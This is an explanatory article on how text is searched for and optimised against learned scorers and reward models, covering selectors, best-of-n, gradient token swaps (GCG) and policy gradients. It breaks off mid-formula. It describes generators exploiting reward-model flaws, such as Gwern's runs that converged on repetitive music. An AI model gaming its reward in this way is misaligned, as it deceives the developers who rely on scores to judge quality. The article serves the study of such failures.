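# Searching for text that a learned scorer rates highly, and why the top result may be short and uniform instead of good

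## What a selector is and what its score means

A learned scorer is a model that reads a text, usually with the prompt that led to it, and predicts with a single number how good or how popular the text will be. Some developers use the scorer to pick which of several machine-written candidates to publish, and a scorer used this way is called a selector. Others train a text generator to produce text that scores higher. Both are ways of searching for high-scoring text, but the text with the highest score may not be the best, and it can be odd in recognisable ways, such as being very short and uniform or very long.

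### Frank, a bot with a selector

Frank was a bot on the blogging site Tumblr, with the account name nostalgebraist-autoresponder. The blogger nostalgebraist built it on a language model, a program that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For each post, the model wrote about ten candidates, and several classifiers, models that estimate which category an input belongs to, chose among them. The most important classifier predicted engagement, meaning whether a post would get a lot of likes and reblogs relative to a rolling mean of posts from around the same time.

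The rolling mean matters because Frank became much more popular over its lifetime. A hypothetical post with 60 likes and reblogs did well if posts from those weeks averaged 30, but poorly if a later, larger audience gave the average post 120. A scorer trained on raw counts would have partly learned to predict when a post was published, and comparing each count with the rolling mean removes most of that effect.

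What remains still doesn't measure quality. As nostalgebraist puts it, the engagement was not specifically positive or negative, so a reblog that mocked a post counted as much as one that praised it.

This target suited the bot's later aim. Frank started as a simulation of nostalgebraist, meant to amuse its maker and some friends. It ran on versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and its posts were often incoherent. As the audience grew, the aim shifted to entertaining Tumblr users in general. nostalgebraist moved to better base models as they came out, ending with Llama 1 13B, and trained them on more and more of other people's Tumblr posts, which diluted the original voice. An extra round of training on nostalgebraist's own blog restored some of that voice, but the imitation stayed loose. nostalgebraist attributes much of the remaining difference to the selector, which chose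 posts for engagement, so the posts on Frank's blog were not a representative sample of the model's writing.

The classifiers were small. Each consisted, as nostalgebraist recalls, of one transformer block (a type of layer that language models have dozens of) and a linear layer. They took as input the activations, the internal numbers that the generating model had already computed, which saved memory. Activations from the middle layers worked best by far, especially for something as abstract as engagement. Because the selector relied on the generator's activations, a new base model required a new selector.

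nostalgebraist thinks selection made the bot often very funny and, if anything, less sycophantic. This is a maker's impression, and the examples behind it are hand-picked. It concerns the published posts in general and gives no hint of which ones the selector scored highest. A funny bot is compatible with almost anything at the top of the scale.

Ten candidates is also a small pool. *The Tail and the Judge*, a thesis on reinforcement learning, argues that selection can fail in exactly two ways. The pool may contain nothing worth choosing, or the selector may be wrong where it matters. Frank's main risk was a poor pool. Every candidate was an ordinary product of the language model, so the worst a bad selector could do was publish the weakest of ten ordinary posts. With a million candidates, or a search over all possible text, the pool almost certainly contains something good, so the outcome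 depends on the selector.

### Scores from yes-or-no labels

A language model's basic training grades each token as the model predicts it. Gwern, in *GPT-2 Preference Learning*, links persistent flaws such as repetition to this focus on one word at a time. A scorer grades the whole text at once, and someone has to label whole texts to train it.

The simplest label is a yes or a no, and what the score means depends on how that label is defined. *Linguistic Elements of Engaging Customer Service Discourse on Social Media* (2022) counts an exchange between a company and a customer as "engagement" if it has more than one response. The researchers trained two classifiers on that label, a logistic regression on features of the language and RoBERTa, a neural network that takes the text itself as input. Both models predict whether the exchange continues, so a customer who replies angrily still counts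 as engaged.

Internally, a classifier of this type computes a number z that can take any value, positive or negative, and then squeezes it into a probability p with the sigmoid function:

p = σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The number z is the logit. Solving the formula for z gives z = ln(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds. A probability of 0.5 gives a logit of 0, 0.9 gives about 2.2, and 0.99 gives about 4.6.

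Training uses a penalty called binary cross-entropy, which is −ln(p) if the true label is yes and −ln(1 − p) if it is no. If the classifier returns p = 0.8, the penalty is 0.22 for a yes and 1.61 for a no. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the average penalty, which is lowest when p matches the actual share of yes labels among texts the model cannot distinguish. So a score of 0.8 from a well-fitted classifier means that about four in five of the texts it cannot distinguish from this one were labeled yes.

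Ranking texts by the probability p or the logit z gives the same order, because the sigmoid always rises, but p cannot exceed 1 while z has no upper limit. Going from 0.99 to 0.999 adds less than one percentage point to the probability and 2.3 to the logit. Someone who watches logits during a search will therefore seem to see steady progress even for texts where the labels can barely confirm it, since telling one failure in a hundred from one in a thousand takes hundreds of labelled texts of that kind.

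The probability that a post will exceed a threshold also doesn't measure how far it will exceed it. Suppose a safe post has a 90% chance of getting slightly more likes than average, and a strange one has a 30% chance of getting fifty times the average. A classifier trained to predict whether a post will beat the average would correctly rank the safe post first, while a scorer trained to predict the expected number of likes would correctly rank the strange one first, by a wide margin.

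### Scores from comparisons

Often there is no natural yes or no. Two summaries of the same article may both be acceptable and one of them still better. Developers then show people pairs of texts, record which text of each pair they prefer, and train a reward model: a scorer whose number r(text) should be higher for the preferred one. The usual link between the numbers and the choices is the Bradley–Terry model:

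P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

This is the same sigmoid, now applied to the difference between two scores. If r(A) = 2.0 and r(B) = 0.5, the difference is 1.5, and σ(1.5) is about 0.82, so the model predicts that about 82 out of 100 raters would choose A. If a third text has r(C) = −1.0, B is also 1.5 ahead of C and should beat it about 82% of the time. A is 3.0 ahead of C and should beat it about 95% of the time.

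For each recorded comparison, the training penalty is −ln σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)). If A scores 1.5 higher than B, the penalty is 0.20 when the rater chose A and 1.70 when the rater chose B. In the second case, training pushes the two scores closer together or reverses their order. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding 100 to every score would change no prediction. A reward of 2.0 therefore means nothing without another reward to compare it with, whereas a classifier's logit of 2.0 translates directly into a probability of 0.88.

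Bradley–Terry is older than reward models and does not need a neural network. *Getting Claude to rank the Inkhaven bloggers* applies it to posts from a writing residency whose participants publish one every day for thirty days. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 received eight posts at a time, with a description of the residency and its audience, and ranked them. Each ranking of eight posts contains 28 pairwise results. The author compares the method to Elo ratings in chess, which also predict results only from the difference between two players' ratings.

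Plain Bradley–Terry scores only the posts that were compared, just as a chess rating exists only for players who have played games. A reward model computes its score from the text, so it can also score text that nobody has ever compared with anything. People build reward models for this reason, but it also means that the scores can go wrong unnoticed.

The formula also assumes that all the preferences fit on a single scale. If raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no three scores can reproduce those preferences, and if the cycle is perfectly balanced, the best fit gives all three texts the same score. Similarly, when half the raters love a text and half hate it, the reward model learns a middling score, the same one it would learn for a text that leaves everyone indifferent.

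The number of comparisons matters too. Gwern tried the full procedure, training a network to predict quality and then training the generator against its predictions, but could not get better output. Gwern thought that too few ratings may have been the cause.

### How far the prediction reaches

With either kind of label, the score is a prediction fitted to the texts that people labelled, so its accuracy on other texts has to be measured. Dubach's *Social Media Success Prediction* describes a model that scores titles on Hacker News, a site where users vote on links. Dubach first tested the model on a random portion of the data, which inflated the results because similar stories appeared in both the training and test portions. Testing on later posts gave lower figures. Of the 10% of posts that the model rated most promising, 62% reached 100 points, about 1.9 times the rate for randomly chosen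 posts.

That result makes the scorer useful, but it also implies that roughly a third of all the posts in the evaluation reached 100 points, and that 38% of the posts the model rated highest did not. No scorer of titles could avoid some of these misses, because a title doesn't show the timing or circumstances of its submission. The later posts were still Hacker News titles written by people who wanted votes, so the drop came from a very small change from the training data.

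*Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026) measured how much of a text's popularity depends on the text itself, in a simulation of language-model agents, which may well behave differently from people. A linear regression on post length, writing style, the underlying model and the agent's persona explained about 26% of the variation in the average number of comments an agent's posts drew. Length alone explained 17.5% and style alone 19.2%, with considerable overlap. Model and persona added almost nothing beyond these two coarse surface features. If human engagement data are similar, training would reward a scorer for using length as a cue. The figures don't show whether longer posts drew more comments or fewer, and a scorer could learn either pattern.

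All of these tests cover familiar kinds of text, but the scorer returns a number for any string of tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, roughly that of GPT-2, there are about 10^470 different texts of exactly one hundred tokens. Even a million labelled examples would be a tiny fraction of these, and they would all fall within the small region of text that somebody had a reason to write. Outside that region, the scorer still returns a score, but there are no nearby labels to constrain it.

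### The highest-scoring text

The argmax of a set is its highest-scoring item, and what that item is like depends on the set. The argmax of ten candidates for one Frank post is a decent post that also had some luck. Many systems also keep a log of past candidates and the scores they received at the time, and the argmax of a log may be the highest-scoring of hundreds of thousands. Probably nobody has ever written the argmax over all possible texts, and the language model might not produce it in the lifetime of the universe.

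To get nearer to it, developers can change the generator. In this role the generator goes by the name of policy: a model that assigns a probability to every possible text, and that training can push towards texts with higher scores. The standard measure of how far the push has gone is the KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence) between the new policy π and the original π₀:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = the average, over texts drawn from π, of ln(π(text) / π₀(text))

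Divergence is measured in nats, which are like bits but use the natural logarithm. An unchanged policy has a divergence of 0. If the new policy always writes one particular text, and the old one wrote it once in a thousand attempts, the divergence is ln 1000, or about 6.9 nats. If the new policy always writes a particular hundred-token text, and the old one would have chosen each token with probability one in ten, the divergence is about 230 nats. A large divergence is not necessarily bad, since a policy that switches from English to French has changed greatly and may still write well. But if the labelled texts came from the original policy or something like it, the divergence roughly indicates how far a search has moved from the kind of text on which the scorer was checked.

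If computing power were unlimited and somebody found the text with the highest possible score, it might be a masterpiece. It might also be six words long, one phrase repeated over and over, or an essay that never ends because every further paragraph adds a little to the total. A short, repetitive post at the top of a log doesn't show which of these is true, because it could be there for several reasons. The scorer may combine evidence in a way that favours such texts. The post may have come top by chance among a great many candidates. An earlier version of the scorer may have graded it on a more generous scale, or in answer to an easier prompt. Or the training data may have contained nothing like it, in which case its score is a guess.

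## Ways to search for high-scoring text

A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^5 texts of one token, 10^10 texts of two tokens and 10^100 texts of twenty. A scorer that handles a thousand texts a second can score all the one-token texts in under two minutes, but it would need about four months for the two-token texts and about 32,000 years for the three-token texts. For all but the shortest texts, a search can check only a tiny share of the possibilities, and search methods differ in how they choose which texts to check.

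### Scoring every one-token text

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) uses ten public reward models to score answers to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Each model scores every token in its vocabulary as an answer, and the tokens are then sorted by score. There are about 128,000 tokens for models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma 2, and many are word fragments, pieces of computer code, emoji or odd kinds of whitespace. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) uses the same exhaustive search.

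It takes less compute to look up which first token a fine-tuned language model assigns the highest probability. When Christian and colleagues tried this, the top of the list was mostly common tokens such as "The" and "A". These tokens are likely to begin an answer, but that doesn't mean the answer would be rated highly.

Exhaustively scoring one-token texts takes one pass of the scorer per token and is certain to find the highest-scoring one. It also produces all the other scores, so a researcher can see whether thousands of other tokens score almost as high. Because these texts all have the same length, the search can't show whether the scorer prefers short texts to long ones. Exhaustive scoring becomes impractical at two tokens, where even the smaller vocabulary gives 16 billion combinations. A hand-picked list can include slightly longer texts, but only those somebody thought to add. For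 example, Christian and colleagues also graded more than 7,000 people, things and concepts from Wikipedia, with names averaging two words.

### Best-of-n

Best-of-n samples n candidates from the generator for a prompt and selects the one with the highest score. Frank's selector did roughly this, with n at about ten. The method takes n generations and n scorer passes, which can all run at the same time. It needs only the scores, so it works with any scorer.

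Best-of-n also stays close to ordinary text. It can select a text only if that text is among the n draws, so it makes no text more than n times as likely as it is in a single draw. If the generator writes a strange post once in a billion samples, best-of-10,000 will select it at most once in 100,000 runs.

The KL divergence has a similar limit. Suppose that no two texts have the same score and that every single text is very improbable. Let u be the share of the generator's output that scores below a given text. For one random draw, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n draws, its probability density is n·u^(n−1), which piles up near 1. That density is also the ratio of new probability to old, so the divergence is the average of its logarithm. The average of ln u for the best of n draws is −1/n, which gives

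KL = ln n + (n − 1)·(−1/n) = ln n − (n − 1)/n

With ten candidates this is 2.30 − 0.90 = 1.40 nats.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* that this formula, which many papers had quoted as exact, is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a generator with two equally likely outputs, one of which scores higher. Adding candidates can only raise the higher-scoring output's probability from one half to one, so the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. They also showed that the formula overstates the divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the most likely text. If no text has more than a one-in-a-million chance and n is 10, the error is below 0.0002 nats. The formula is therefore safe to use for a paragraph-long post with a modest n, but it can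 be far off for one-word answers.

How much score does the selection buy? If the scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the expected highest of n draws is

E(n) = n ∫ x Φ(x)^(n−1) φ(x) dx

where φ is the bell curve and Φ is the share of it that lies below x. This is a special case of the integral in *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022). It has no general closed form, so people compute it numerically or approximate it. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give (0.2069 ln ln n + 0.942)^4, which is within about 0.01 of the numerical values below.

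| Candidates (n) | Upper bound on KL divergence, in nats | Expected highest score, in standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 3.85 |

Going from 10 candidates to 10,000 takes a thousand times as much computation and, if scores are normally distributed, raises the expected best score by 2.31 standard deviations. Only 0.61 of that comes from the last tenfold increase, from 1,000 to 10,000. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives an upper bound of √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the mean for n candidates, so doubling the bound means raising n to its fourth power. Real scores are only roughly normal. The best score rises faster than this when the distribution has a long upper tail, and it can't exceed 1 when the score is a probability.

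The win rate flattens even sooner. Each of n + 1 independent draws is equally likely to score highest, so the best of n outscores one fresh draw with probability n/(n + 1) if there are no ties. That is already 91% at n = 10.

Best-of-n can't find text that the generator practically never writes. Lin and Zhang (2026) try to overcome this limit with gradients in *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*.

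### Swapping tokens with the help of a gradient

A scorer is a neural network, so software can compute how its output would respond to small changes in its input. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a method that comes from research on attacking language models, uses this to search among real texts:

1. Start from a text of some fixed length, which may be random.
2. Write each token as a row of 100,000 numbers, all of them 0 except for a single 1 that marks the token. Multiplying this row by a matrix gives the token's embedding, the vector with which the network actually computes.
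3. Compute the gradient of the score with respect to all these numbers.
4. At each position, use the gradient to shortlist a few hundred replacement tokens.
5. Build a few dozen new texts, each with one token swapped for a token from the shortlist, run the scorer on them, keep the best text and repeat.

The shortlist saves a great deal of work. A twenty-token text has two million possible single-token swaps, and testing all of them would take two million scorer passes. One backward pass through the network gives an estimate for every swap at once:

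change in score ≈ (new embedding − old embedding) · (gradient of the score at the old embedding)

This estimate is only a hint, because a gradient predicts the effect of very small movements, and the jump from one token to another is not very small. Suppose embeddings had a single dimension and the score were 4x − x². The current token sits at 0, where the slope is 4, and the alternatives sit at 1 and 5. The gradient predicts a gain of 4 for the token at 1 and a gain of 20 for the token at 5, but the real changes are +3 and −5. The score does rise in the direction the gradient indicates, but it peaks at x = 2 and is below its starting value by x = 5. This is why step 5 tests the shortlist with the real scorer.

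In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) measured how well gradients identify useful token swaps. They searched for text that strongly activates a latent, one of thousands of directions that an auxiliary network called a sparse autoencoder had found inside Google's model Gemma 2 2B. A latent's strength is a single number computed from a text, so the search problem has the same form as with a scorer, although a reward model may be easier or harder to optimize. For 50 latents, they took texts from earlier searches and tried two sets of 64 swaps, one drawn from the 1,024 tokens with the best gradients and the other from tokens to which the language model assigned high probability at that position.

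Within the gradient's shortlist, highly ranked tokens improved the text barely more often than low-ranked ones, but the largest improvements clustered near the top. In the other set, many swaps that worked had poor gradient ranks, and the tokens the gradient rated worst were mostly punctuation and formatting. So the gradient can help find an occasional large improvement, but a token's absence from the shortlist is only weak evidence against it.

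The search can also get stuck at a local maximum, a text that no single swap improves although a better text exists elsewhere. When Cardoso and colleagues repeated runs from the same starting text, the gap between the best and worst result was typically a fifth of the highest strength they had recorded for natural text. Starting from text written by a language model gave a better final result than starting from random text in 62% of cases. A single run is therefore weak evidence of which text scores highest. Several runs from different starts are practical, since a run took about 80 seconds on one graphics card for texts of about ten tokens.

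Christian and colleagues' exhaustive search was limited to one token, so they adapted GCG to reward models to search longer texts. For texts of two to five tokens, the original algorithm tended to loop, and they needed a published modification to prevent this. Their search often ended in ungrammatical text because nothing in it favours grammar. It also only swaps tokens, so the result has the same number of tokens as the starting text. Testing whether a scorer prefers short texts therefore requires running the search at several lengths and comparing the highest-scoring results.

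Beam search builds the text from left to right and needs no gradient. Cardoso and colleagues tested a version that keeps the 128 best partial texts, extends each with 32 tokens that are likely under the language model, and again keeps the best 128. GCG reached a higher strength than beam search on 56% of 486 latents, and the two methods tended to fail on different latents. ADAPT, which starts with a beam search and then swaps tokens, beat GCG on 70% of latents and beam search on 84%.

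A search that can only append tokens may produce repetitive text even if repetition doesn't raise the score. Cardoso and colleagues measure a latent's strength at the last token. They point out that if a latent responds only to the word "foo", an append-only search will keep adding "foo", because each new last token has to trigger the latent again. The result is "foo foo foo", although a single "foo" after a well-chosen beginning might score higher.

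### Gradient ascent on embeddings

GCG uses the gradient to make a shortlist and then goes back to real tokens. In *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation*, Gwern proposed using the gradient for the whole search, an idea that came from failing to train a generator against a reward model. Training could take days, and a run tended to end with the generator producing a single, highly repetitive piece of music that exploited some flaw in the reward model. Gwern could rate such pieces badly and retrain the reward model, but a day or two later the next run would end with a different repetitive piece.

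Gwern's diagnosis was that reinforcement learning treats the reward model as a sealed box that returns a number. In fact it is a neural network, and its gradient already indicates how to change a text to raise the score. The proposal drops the generator and edits the texts directly:

1. Convert a text, random or existing, into its sequence of embeddings.
2. Hold the reward model fixed, compute the gradient of the score with respect to the embeddings, and move them a small step uphill.
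3. Repeat until the score exceeds the average of the previous collection of texts, or until a set number of steps has passed.
4. Replace the old collection with the improved one and, if a fast generator is needed, train one to imitate it.

Each step takes one forward and one backward pass through the scorer. Gwern expected two advantages. First, every step can revise the whole text, whereas a generator commits to one token at a time. Second, eleven searches from different random starts would probably expose several flaws in the reward model at once, while a reinforcement-learning run exposes one.

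The weak point is converting the optimised embeddings back to words, which Gwern named as one of the most likely drawbacks. In the one-dimensional example, gradient ascent climbs to x = 2, which scores 4, but the nearest token is at x = 1 and scores 3. In a real text, this happens at every position and in thousands of dimensions, and each rounded token also changes the context for scoring the others. *Fluent dreaming for language models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024) cites earlier work in which an optimised embedding could lose its effect when replaced with the nearest token, and searches among real tokens for that reason.

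Later methods try to keep the search closer to text. *Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space* (2025) describes SEA, a method close to Gwern's proposal. SEA adjusts the logits, the numbers a language model converts into token probabilities, at every position of an answer. Each step follows the reward model's gradient with added random noise, so that the search explores instead of going straight to the nearest local maximum. The paper reports better results than searches that only choose among sampled texts.

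Lin and Zhang tested SEA with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and got less favourable results. When another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, graded the answers for helpfulness, SEA averaged 7.34, the unaided generator 8.03 and best-of-64 8.67. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions with definite answers, SEA raised accuracy from 84.0% to 87.8%, but best-of-64 reached 92.8%. Lin and Zhang attribute SEA's poor results to incoherent text. They were promoting a rival method, so their figures may understate SEA's performance, but incoherence is to be expected from a search that moves through points that correspond to no text.

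One difficulty is choosing what to feed the scorer during the search. A weighted average of many tokens' embeddings provides a usable gradient but is unlike anything in the scorer's training data. A single sampled token is the kind of input the scorer was trained on, but sampling interrupts the gradient. *Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment* (2026) blends the two, in proportions that depend on how uncertain the generator is at each position.

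Another approach is to search over a compressed vector, which a separate model turns into the whole text. *Reinforcement Learning via Value Gradient Flow* (2026) allows the search to use either such a vector or ordinary token embeddings, and converts the result to tokens only at the end. With a compressed vector, the text will be fluent if the separate model writes fluently from any vector. The paper also proves that the search can reach text that the original generator could not produce. This helps when the generator never writes anything good, but it also removes a protection that best-of-n has. Best-of-n can make no text more than n times as likely as it was under the original generator.

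### Evolutionary search

An evolutionary search keeps a population of texts, makes altered copies, scores the copies and lets the best survive. It can combine this with a fluency penalty. Thompson and colleagues maximise

target(text) − λ · (average of −ln p(token))

where p is the probability that a language model gives each token after the ones before it. Improbable text has a high average and pays a high penalty. The weight λ sets the exchange rate between target and fluency, and since nobody knows the right rate in advance, their algorithm, Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), tries eight at once. Each member of a population of eight texts produces 32 copies with one token changed, chosen from a gradient shortlist as in GCG. For each of the eight weights, the algorithm then keeps whichever of the 256 copies does best. After 300 rounds it has tested 76,800 copies to find a handful of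 twelve-token texts, ranging from fluent and moderately effective to garbled and very effective.

In one experiment, Thompson and colleagues searched for text that would make the language model Pythia-12B predict "dog" as the next word. The score was the logit of "dog" minus the highest logit of any other token. They report fluency as perplexity, the exponential of the average in the formula, which is about 40 for typical twelve-token excerpts of ordinary text. Most of the available score came with little loss of fluency. A fairly natural phrase with a perplexity of 72 scored −1.58, so "dog" was not the top prediction, while a clumsier one with a perplexity of 208 scored 3.24. Text with a perplexity of 18,840, a jumble of words and code symbols, reached only 4.62. Thompson and colleagues banned "dog" from the text because the search otherwise often just repeated the target word several times.

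The algorithm gets stuck as easily as GCG does, so every 30 rounds it discards all but one text and rebuilds the population. Even with these restarts, sixty runs on one neuron of the same model, from different random starts, ended with maximum strengths between 2.4 and 10.2.

Cardoso and colleagues added fluency penalties of different sizes to GCG and found that larger ones reduced how strongly its texts activated the target latents. Human raters found the texts no easier to interpret with a moderate penalty than without one. The raters' result may be specific to these targets, because a latent usually responds to one concept, and a text that triggers it strongly tends to contain that concept in recognisable form, whether or not the text is fluent. A text that gets a high score from a scorer of whole posts may not contain any recognisable concept, and someone who wants a publishable post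 needs fluency in any case. EPO did worse than plain GCG on 63% of their latents. They attribute this to EPO filling its population with minor variants of one text, while their version of GCG worked on six texts independently.

Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025), in *ContextBench*, likewise found it hard to get both a strong effect and fluent language with current methods, and built two variants of EPO to address this. One periodically uses a large language model to write new versions of the current texts. The other freezes the tokens that contribute most and uses a second model to rewrite everything around them.

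An evolutionary search doesn't need gradients if a language model makes all the changes. *Self-Improving Language Models with Bidirectional Evolutionary Search* (2026) alternates between extending candidate solutions and recombining or condensing existing ones, often by prompting a model. The paper argues that recombination produces candidates that extension alone would rarely reach, and that it is worthwhile even if few of them are improvements, because the search can discard the rest. This relies on accurate scoring, because with a flawed scorer the few candidates kept may be ones it scores too highly.

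### Guided decoding

The methods so far mostly score finished texts. Guided decoding intervenes while the generator is writing. At each step it takes the generator's most probable next tokens and adjusts their chances using a model V that predicts the final score from the text so far. In the algorithm of *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025), each candidate token gets the value

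ln(generator's probability) + β · V(text so far, including the token)

and the next token is a random draw weighted accordingly. Suppose the generator gives one token a probability of 0.6 and another 0.1, and V predicts final scores of 1 and 2. The generator alone prefers the first token six to one. With β = 1, the preference shrinks to about 2.2 to one. With β = 3, it reverses, and the second token is over three times as likely as the first.

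These shifts add up over a text. If guidance shifts the generator by an average of 0.1 nats per token, the total shift over a 200-token post is 20 nats. Best-of-n would need more than a billion candidates to match that. A guided text can therefore look normal token by token, since every token was among the probable ones, even though the generator would almost never have written the whole text without guidance.

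*Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of learning from rewards, points out that token-level guidance has to query the reward model for every candidate token at every step. With twenty candidates per step and 200 steps, one post takes 4,000 queries, compared with ten for best-of-10. Working in segments takes fewer queries than token-level guidance. The generator writes, say, ten versions of the next sentence, and the search keeps the best and moves on. For a ten-sentence post, this takes as much writing as ten whole posts but applies selection ten times instead of once. Beirami and colleagues note that such block-by-block selection generally matches ordinary best-of-n's trade-off between reward and divergence with about a tenth of the candidates.

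Guidance works poorly when V is wrong about unfinished text, and an ordinary reward model often is because it is trained on complete texts. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) addresses this by training a reward model so that its output after each token predicts its own final score. One pass over a text then gives a prediction at every token, and the difference between neighbouring predictions shows how much each token raised or lowered the expected score. Because V predicts the final score, a clumsy opening that usually leads to good posts gets a high value.

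*Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* instead trains V to predict the score of the best possible continuation. Suppose one opening always leads to a score of 5, and another leads to 10 one time in ten and otherwise to 0. If V predicts the average score, it rates the first opening at 5 and the second at 1, but if it predicts the best score, it rates them at 5 and 10. Predicting the average works better if the generator will finish the post without guidance. Predicting the best score suits a search for the highest-scoring text, provided that the guidance continues and is good enough to find the rare ending.

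Lin and Zhang combine guided decoding with gradients. In their method, the generator writes normally until its prediction of the next token is very uncertain. The method then inserts a token that the reward model's gradient favours and lets the generator continue. It tries several versions of the resulting segment and keeps the one with the highest reward. They use the gradient only at these few points because they find the token-level gradients of large reward models noisy and sometimes inconsistent in meaning.

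### Training the policy

Policy training changes the generator itself, so it doesn't require a separate search for each post. It usually needs only the scores of sampled texts. *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (2026) also uses the reward model's gradient, computed at the response the generator wrote, to estimate which token changes would raise the reward.

### The methods side by side

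| Method | Does it need the scorer's gradient? | Does it keep text fluent? | How far can it move from ordinary text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring every one-token text | No | No, many tokens are fragments or code | To any token, but only one token long |
| Best-of-n | No | Yes, as fluent as the generator | No text becomes more than n times as likely |
| Gradient-guided swaps | Yes | No, unless a penalty enforces it | To any text of the chosen length |
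| Gradient ascent on embeddings | Yes | Often not, though a good decoder can help | To points that match no text at all |
| Evolutionary search | Optional | With a fluency penalty, or if a language model makes the changes | As far as the penalty allows |
| Guided decoding | Usually not | Mostly, less so as β grows | A little per token, which adds up over a long text |
| Training the policy | Usually not | Not by itself | Further the longer training continues, unless a penalty holds it back |

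## Why policy gradients struggle when the text is long

The usual way to train a generator towards higher scores is the policy gradient, which makes a sampled text more likely if it scored above a baseline and less likely if it scored below. The longer the text, the less we can learn from its score about any one token, and the harder it is to reuse texts that an earlier version of the generator wrote.

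### The basic estimator

Let π(y) be the probability that the generator writes the text y, and R(y) the text's score. Training tries to raise the average score:

J = Σ_y π(y) R(y)

The scorer stays fixed, so only π depends on the generator's weights, and the gradient is ∇J = Σ_y R(y) ∇π(y). Here ∇ stands for the direction in which to move the weights. The sum runs over every possible text, so nobody can compute it directly. But ∇π(y) equals π(y) ∇ log π(y), which turns the sum into an average over texts that the generator itself writes:

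∇J = Σ_y π(y) R(y) ∇ log π(y)

A sample of texts is enough to estimate an average. The probability of a text is the product of its token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum over tokens. Subtracting a constant b from every score changes nothing on average, because Σ_y π(y) ∇ log π(y) is the gradient of the total probability, which always equals 1. Each sampled text therefore contributes

(R − b) Σ_t ∇ log π(y_t | y_<t)

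In this formula, y_t is the token at position t, and y_<t is everything before it, including the prompt. The gradient ∇ log π(y_t | y_<t) is the change in the weights that most quickly makes this token more likely at that position, and Σ_t adds up these changes over the whole text. R is the score, b is the baseline, usually an average score, and R − b is the advantage. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, give the same derivation in a slightly more general form, where b may depend on the text before token t.

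The baseline b matters in practice, even though its effect on the gradient averages to zero. Suppose all scores lie between 100 and 101. Without a baseline, every sampled text, good or bad, is made more likely with a weight of about 100, and the small differences in score only show after a vast number of samples. With b = 100.5, updates make the better texts more likely and the worse ones less likely from the start.

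### One score for every token

The same number R − b multiplies every token's term. If a 200-token post scores 2 points above the baseline, training makes all 200 tokens more likely, including the clumsy ones. The credit assignment problem is to work out which tokens contributed to the score. The basic estimator solves it by averaging over many samples. A clumsy token will also appear in poor posts, and with enough samples the changes to its probability will average out to the right value.

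A toy case shows how many samples that takes. Suppose every position offers two equally likely tokens, with merits of +1 and −1, and the score is the average merit of the text's T tokens. Picking the better token at one position raises the score by 2/T, while random choices at the other positions give the score a standard deviation of about 1/√T. If half of n texts have the better token at that position and half have the worse one, the difference between the two groups' average scores has a standard error of about 2/√(nT). The effect is therefore about √(n/T) standard errors, and reaching two standard errors takes about 4T texts.

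That means 80 texts when the text has 20 tokens and 4,000 texts when it has 1,000. One batch tests all positions at once, but each text is also 50 times as long, so the total rises 2,500-fold, from 1,600 tokens to 4 million. Scoring by the sum of the merits instead of the average makes no difference, because the effect and the noise grow by the same factor.

Properties of the whole text become easier to detect as texts get longer. Suppose half the texts are in a style that adds 0.2 to the merit of every token. The style changes the score by 0.2 at any length, while the noise shrinks with length. Detecting the effect would take about 20 texts at 20 tokens each, but at 1,000 tokens, one text with the style and one without would be enough. Policy-gradient training on long texts should therefore pick up tone, length or repetitiveness well before it learns which word belongs in which place.

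The noise also grows with length in tasks other than language. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017) made this argument for game-playing and simulated robots in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*. If single actions barely correlate with the final result, Σ_t ∇ log π is a sum of T uncorrelated terms, and the variance of the gradient estimate grows nearly in proportion to T. They proposed adding random noise to the network's weights instead of its actions and keeping the changes that led to good results. The variance of that method doesn't depend on the number of steps, but on most of the Atari games they tried, it needed 3 to 10 times as much data to match the results of a policy-gradient method.

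Texts have become longer since then. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, Zhang (2026) estimates that a typical answer had about 500 tokens in the preference training of 2022 and 2023, while answers to hard competition mathematics have 10,000 to more than 30,000. Agents that browse, use tools and write code commonly produce 100,000 to 500,000 tokens before they receive a single score. If such an agent makes one bad tool call in its third turn and the task fails, dozens of correct later actions get the same penalty. Zhang counts 56 methods published between January 2024 and July 2026 for assigning credit more finely.

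### Reusing old samples

A generator writes one token after another, so extra hardware does little to speed up a single long text. Developers therefore sample a large batch and use it for several updates. After the first update the generator has changed, and the rest of the batch comes from a policy that is slightly out of date. The standard correction, importance sampling, multiplies each text's contribution by its importance ratio:

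π(y) / π_old(y) = Π_t π(y_t | y_<t) / π_old(y_t | y_<t)

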